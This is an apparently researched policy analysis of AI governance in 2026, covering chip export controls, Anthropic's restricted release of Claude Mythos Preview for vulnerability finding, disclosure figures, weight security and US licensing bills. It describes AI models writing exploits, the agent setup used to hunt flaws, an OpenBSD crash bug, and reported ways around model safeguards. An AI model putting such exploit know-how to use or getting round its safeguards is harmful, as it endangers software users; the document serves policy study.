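Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI thinks it could be 6% at most. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei is using up foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and with only Chinese HBM its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

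Satellite images show a similar gap between individual data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, because cooling capacity limits how much power the computers can use. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site was running 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

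Export controls only partly explain why Chinese AI companies have bought fewer chips than American ones, because the American companies also have far more money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought fewer chips in an open market too. Prices give mixed evidence on whether the controls make chips scarce in China. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, which suggests that they do. But CNAS cites a *Financial Times* article from September 2024 reporting that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so the controls had not made chips scarce for everyone there by then.

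Moonshot's plans are more direct evidence that the controls matter. The company usually puts out a major release about every six months. In a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, people familiar with the matter said Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027.

The controls would affect the lag of open-weight models less than they would affect Moonshot. If Moonshot were the only company that mattered, and each new model still came as close to the frontier as before, doubling the time between its releases would add six months to the lag at its longest and about three months on average. But Z.ai, DeepSeek or an American company might publish a model in the meantime. Moonshot may also keep part of its access through licenses or smaller data centers, and the report of what Moonshot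 expects comes from anonymous sources describing a worst case.

Data center operators seem to take the new rule seriously. The Business Times reported that operators in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, fell 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Other things affect that price, so the fall is only weak evidence that Chinese customers are leaving.

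### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics of the controls argue that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to train models more efficiently, so American companies will eventually lose both a market and their advantage. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. In 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips,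 while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72.

The production figures are hard to reconcile with the executive's optimism. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for customers at home. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, losing some Chinese customers to Nvidia would not immediately reduce its output. But a guaranteed home market could still encourage investment in factories that take years to build.

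Chinese developers also prefer American chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this partly to the buggy, poorly documented software for Chinese chips. CNAS counted 22 notable models that companies had developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips. That count predates much of the recent progress, so it is better evidence of how slowly the switch to Chinese chips began than of where it stands now.

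China probably would not have stayed dependent on American chips even if the United States had kept selling them. Its chip program began years before the AI boom, and when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing restricted the imports. The controls probably sped up a policy China already wanted.

The argument about efficiency is harder to settle. Chinese developers have a reason to economize on chips, and DeepSeek pretrained V3 on only 2,048 of them. But companies with plenty of chips also gain from efficient methods, and they can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes. A shortage of chips may have made Chinese companies more inventive without making them better off than they would have been with more chips.

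The controls may become less effective later in the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Huawei's weaker processors would then limit it more than its memory supply, and it plans to improve them by stacking circuits on top of each other. Huawei's first AI chip to use this technique is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship something similar.

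### Checking where chips are

The Megaspeed case shows why BIS struggles to catch smugglers. Someone had to visit data centers and count processors to discover that tens of thousands were unaccounted for. CNAS proposes that chip companies add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could require regular proof as a condition of an export license. If a chip stopped reporting, investigators would know which chip was missing and who had bought it, but not where it was.

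Location checks would also bring estimates of smuggling closer to an actual count. Epoch AI's range is so wide largely because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling goes undetected. But the checks wouldn't affect H200s that the government chose to sell to China, or rented chips, which are where their owners say they are. They also wouldn't help much without money for investigations, because someone would still have to find out what happened to each missing chip.

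### Training across many sites

Controls on large data centers would be easier to evade if companies could train a model across many small ones. Connections between sites are normally much slower than those inside a data center, so chips can sit idle for long periods while they wait for data. China may be making progress on this problem. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. The post gives little detail about what the network was running, and the efficiency figure doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model this way.

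If the technique works, China could combine the chips in sites like Horinger, and the comparison with Colossus 2 would matter less, but China's overall shortage of chips would matter just as much.

Abroad, the November rule accounts for this problem by counting linked data centers together if they share resources and divide work as a unit. A Chinese company that wanted the equivalent of 62,000 H100s, roughly enough to perform 10^26 operations in 55 days, the length of V3's run, would have to spread them over at least 83 data centers to keep each one below the threshold. Connecting those sites for a single training run would bring them back under the rule. But the seller needs a license only if it knows how its chips will be used, and the owner of one small data center may not know that its customer is renting from 82 others.

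## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Export controls make it harder for a rival to build a powerful model. A company that has already built one can decline to sell it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company gave access to a small group of organizations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

The restricted release probably kept Mythos-level hacking ability from becoming widely available for about five to seven months. Defenders found far more flaws in that time than they fixed.

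### What Mythos Preview could do

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, and Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with flaws that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way of taking over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

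To search for new flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file and ran the program to test suspected vulnerabilities. A final copy checked whether each report was real and important.

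A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found dozens of problems. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that the other computer has confirmed receiving. If an attacker sent a confirmation with a starting position far outside the valid range, the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD treated that position as both before the gap and after everything already confirmed. It therefore deleted the only item in the list, tried to attach a new item to the deleted one, and crashed.

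Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this skill. It came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models were likely to gain it too.

Outside tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in six, and also finished a second range that no earlier model had. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-writing, and estimates that Mythos is seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

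Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Older models could already find many, and the restricted release brought a surge of spending on finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five reports on curl, one of which identified a real but minor vulnerability.

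### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners on April 7. They were three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could use the model to search their own software and open-source code for flaws, and were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

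On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join the project. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release.

A week later Anthropic released a successor in two forms, described in the model's safety report, or system card (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and blocked hacking and biology tasks, while Mythos 5 remained restricted. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger program with three tiers of access for security professionals. Far more people could apply, but Anthropic still vetted users of its strongest hacking tools.

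### When attackers could get something similar

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale on April 23 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). It was well behind the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners had, and finished "The Last Ones" half as often. Some people argued that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which would mean that the restriction had delayed public access to such abilities by only 16 days, but GPT-5.5 matched an early version that some testers had used. GPT-5.5 also came with safeguards that an attacker would have had to get around.

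An open-weight model is a better marker because its users can remove the safeguards. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested only matched Claude models released between November and February. On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, claimed the best result of any model on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, which would put the model ahead of Mythos 5.

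CyberGym contains 1,507 old software flaws. A model reads a description of each and has to write code that makes the program crash. The description already tells the model what to look for, although Z.ai presents CyberGym as a test of finding vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. By June, Epoch AI considered the best models' scores to be about as high as the test allowed, partly because unclear instructions prevented a perfect score. A small lead on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence that one model is better at hacking than another.

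Later tests rated GLM-5.3 lower. In October, Epoch AI placed it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, whereas matching Mythos Preview would have meant a lag of under five months. Yet GLM-5.3 could do some of what had worried Anthropic, since it turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview had built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The two experiments differ too much to rank the models, but in neither did a human expert have to do the hardest part of the work.

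Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, settled the matter for long attacks by matching Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges.

| Possible end of the restriction | Date in 2026 | Months after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 goes on sale | April 23 | 0.5 |
| Fable 5 goes on sale with hacking blocked | June 9 | 2.1 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | about August 28 | 4.7 |
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | November 4 | 6.9 |

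The range of five to seven months comes from the last two rows. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos Preview threshold, which supports the lower figure, and Epoch AI's index supports the higher one. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, so an open model may have caught up with Mythos Preview somewhat before November. Partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, which lengthened their head start.

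It is harder to say how much of this time the restriction itself gained. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, it would presumably have added safeguards that would have stopped some attackers. But Chinese companies could then have distilled the model, which might have led to a comparable open model sooner.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai also held its model back temporarily. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. According to the model card, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. This is a little surprising, because Axios also reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking exercises.

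According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT license, which lets people use and modify them with almost no conditions. Maintainers take about two weeks, on average, to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. Security partners could use the two-week delay to get a few urgent fixes written, but most users would not have installed them when the weights came out.

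### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners quickly found serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports more than ten thousand of high or critical severity by May 22. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 400 of them.

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla shipped 423 Firefox security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to better ways of directing them.

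Open-source software fared much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and reported what it found to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

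| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them and less than 2% of those Anthropic suspected. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent 3,491 reports and learned of 532 patches, so the backlog grew. The true number of patches is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count how many have.

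The main obstacle was a shortage of people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies working on their own code had less trouble. In three weeks they used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Anthropic's program by November. For many organizations, then, having staff to act on what any good model found mattered more than having access to the best model.

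The figures have attracted criticism. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger in September and found 421 patched flaws in the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that it took too long to report some findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but still regards AI tools as very useful for finding them.

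In late August, with GLM-5.3's weights about to be released, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes their warning that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Hospitals and water plants were among those at risk. Some of the signatories had been using Mythos Preview for over four months by then, and evidently thought much of the defensive work remained.

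### Who chose the beneficiaries

Anthropic chose which organizations got the head start. Its first group had few members from power, water or health care, and organizations in those industries waited eight weeks for the June expansion. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* report naming 14 of the countries in that expansion. All 14 are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Even after the expansion, only about 200 organizations had access, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this good.

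There was a reasonable case for starting with large software makers, because when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, whether or not they are part of Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. But Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic and sell its models, so Anthropic was choosing among organizations with which it had very different business relationships.

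Outsiders could do little to check those choices. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that the company withholds the details of its findings and expects people to trust it. He also denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, a stronger claim than Epoch AI's evidence supports. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but in October it was still admitting people through its own program.

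### Keeping the weights from thieves

Withholding a model works only as long as nobody steals its weights. Glasswing's partners never received the weights, and instead sent requests to Anthropic or to a cloud service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A thief who broke into a partner's systems could misuse its account until somebody closed it, but could not steal the weights from there. Protecting the weights therefore depended on the cloud companies' security as well as Anthropic's.

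Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of protection against theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 2 stops professional hackers who aren't making a special effort, level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 4 stops the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable governments even when they make the theft a top priority, and RAND expected companies to need government help to reach it.

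When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but did not claim to stop the most capable states. Companies reveal little about their defenses, so outsiders can't easily tell how much those defenses have improved. The restriction on Mythos Preview probably protected much better against criminals than against Chinese or Russian intelligence.

Even perfect security would not have made the restriction last much longer. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, which didn't require Anthropic's weights.

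### Withholding discoveries about encryption

Companies can also restrict the publication of what a model discovers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers developed with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both at little risk.

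Publication also let other people check the results. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that checking is easy for HAWK, because anyone can run the attack on a weaker version for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result needs expert scrutiny. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green welcomes the timing, because people are already replacing older public-key methods and can still change which new ones they adopt.

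The companies were more guarded about later findings. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to those findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They had told the American government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it could want a weakness kept quiet to prevent attacks, to use it for spying, or both.

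*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser favors careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The Mythos case supports this, since other developers built models with similar hacking skill within months, and those models may find the same weaknesses. Replacing a widely used cipher takes years. Keeping a particular attack secret may still be wise while engineers prepare a replacement, but they can't design a good one without research into how ciphers are broken.

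## Attempts to license advanced AI models

Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview. Under a licensing scheme, the government would make that decision for every developer the law covered. Governments in the United States have hardly tried licensing. Most proposals failed, or lost their licensing provisions, before any company had to apply for a license. Yet people who call AI uncontrollable often talk as if governments had tried licensing and found it unworkable.

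### What a license needs

A licensing scheme needs a rule for which models require a license. Most American proposals base this rule on training compute, which has the weaknesses described in "DeepSeek-R1 and the falling cost of matching a given capability".

A licensing system also needs a test with a pass mark. An agency might measure how much further novices get toward making a pathogen with the model's help than without it, but it would have to decide in advance how much extra progress is too much. Some authority must also have the power to refuse a license, or the company will still make the decision and testing will only inform the government.

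The hardest part of licensing is applying it to foreign developers. An American agency could refuse a license to Anthropic, but Z.ai can publish weights from China without the agency's permission. The agency could at most punish American companies for hosting or selling the model. It would also have to refuse a license before open weights are published, since nobody can recall them afterward.

### From a licensing agency to SB 1047

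In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred rules for particular uses of AI, and critics such as the investor Marc Andreessen argued that licenses would protect the leading companies from competition. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework centered on an independent licensing body, but Congress never voted on it.

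President Biden's October 2023 order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), asked for much less. It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but not to get its permission for anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have set safety rules for developers of advanced AI models and had the state's attorney general enforce them by suing. It is often remembered as a licensing bill, but no official would have approved a model before release. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor each year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An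 early version would have created a state office to receive developers' safety certifications, but legislators removed the office in August 2024, along with the threat of perjury charges for false statements.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill anyway. Anthropic concluded after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. That is a reasonable criticism of the size and cost rule, but it would support a bill that covered more models, which California did not enact.

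Blumenthal and Hawley tried again in 2025 with a bill for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update, it would have banned developers from deploying a covered model, including by open release, unless they complied, and set a penalty of at least $1 million a day. This was closer to licensing than SB 1047, but developers would only have had to take part in the tests. A bad result would not by itself have blocked release.

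### The export license that nobody had to apply for

The United States came closest to a standing license for models in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule would have required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted many transfers to companies based in the United States and 18 allies, provided the weights stayed in a secure facility. For companies based anywhere else, officials would have denied licenses by default.

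The rule did not apply to open-weight models, because export law generally does not cover published material. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. A developer in China or the United States could therefore legally shrink the rule's coverage by publishing a stronger open model. Open models were only months behind closed ones, so the license requirement would have applied to each closed model for only about that long.

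The Trump administration dropped the rule days before companies had to comply. That ended the license requirement for model weights along with the limits on chips, which had drawn most of the opposition. As a result, it is unknown how well officials would have judged license applications.

### The laws that passed

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, protects employees who report dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of unreasonably risky models. Anthropic endorsed it, but trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still objected.

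New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's SB 53 before signing it that December. From January 2027, developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

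Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, revived SB 1047's requirement for independent audits, which will be annual from 2028. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats this requirement as the law's main difference from the other two. An auditor may find that a company is ignoring its own safety plan, but none of the three laws lets an official refuse permission for a release.

The White House wants Congress to override such laws. Its proposed national framework would also create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-written summary, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). That would rule out the kind of agency Altman described three years earlier.

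### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the same administration's Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards.

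Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 it dropped the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

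The order's legal basis was shaky because BIS had advised companies three times since 2009 that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter complaining that the order took the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 and other models on sale had the same capability. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and presented the order as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models.

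The episode showed that the US government can make an American company withdraw a closed model within hours. It is weak evidence about licensing in general, because the order named two products from one company and officials had published no test that Anthropic could have passed. The order also did not restrict comparable models from other developers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, called American AI policy "still a mess".

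### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

Ten days before that order, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post, reports that the resulting framework lets a company submit a model up to 30 days before release and that the threshold for review is classified. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected to the secrecy and in September urged Trump to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

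The Next Web reported that summer that federal review did not cover open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

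The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. By December 31, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

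An auditor could find problems that a company had missed or chosen to ignore. But the company decides whether to act on them, and no Chinese developer has signed the commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making them legally binding.

### The bills before Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House on July 23. It grew out of a 269-page draft from June, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper (2026). The sponsors then narrowed the parts that would override state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer.

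The FRONTIER Act would have outside evaluators assess the largest developers and let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending a model's deployment (Whitford, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, 2026). It would require licenses for the evaluators but not for the models. An emergency order might work well against a closed model but would usually come too late for an open one. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) called for more. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September.

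Other members of Congress introduced narrower bills the same week, including one from Senator Mark Warner on testing models before deployment and an AI Kill Switch Act that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Developers who publish weights cannot shut down copies on other people's machines, so depending on its wording, the act could amount to a ban on open release.

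In June, Anthropic called for binding rules that went beyond transparency, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web published an article that month titled *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In August, David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

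On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to prove in federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

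Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

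The word "imminent" would be especially hard to apply to open weights. When a developer publishes them, there may be no known attacker or plan, only a likelihood that someone among millions of users will eventually attempt an attack. A judge could find that risk foreseeable but not imminent.

The June shutdown explains why Anthropic would want a judge involved. Hashim quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the company worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether government can enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft bill left out some things the company wants, and promised to rewrite its "not precise enough" language on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers who see a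 draft learn what its author would settle for.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organizations published a letter against restrictions, titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in NVIDIA's copy. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*. It argues that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

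Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a statement it published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using them would be pointless because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out attacks. He would instead keep chips from China, crack down on distillation, and require safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputes, especially for biology, the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

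Critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Sacks wrote that the company wouldn't stop until it had kneecapped open source, and the investor Bill Gurley pointed out that open models compete with its business. The Next Web also saw an inconsistency, because in June Anthropic had complained that restricting its own model would not remove the capability from the world, which is close to the letter's argument about open models. The two positions are compatible, since Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model that it could still monitor and withdraw, though both are also convenient for the company.

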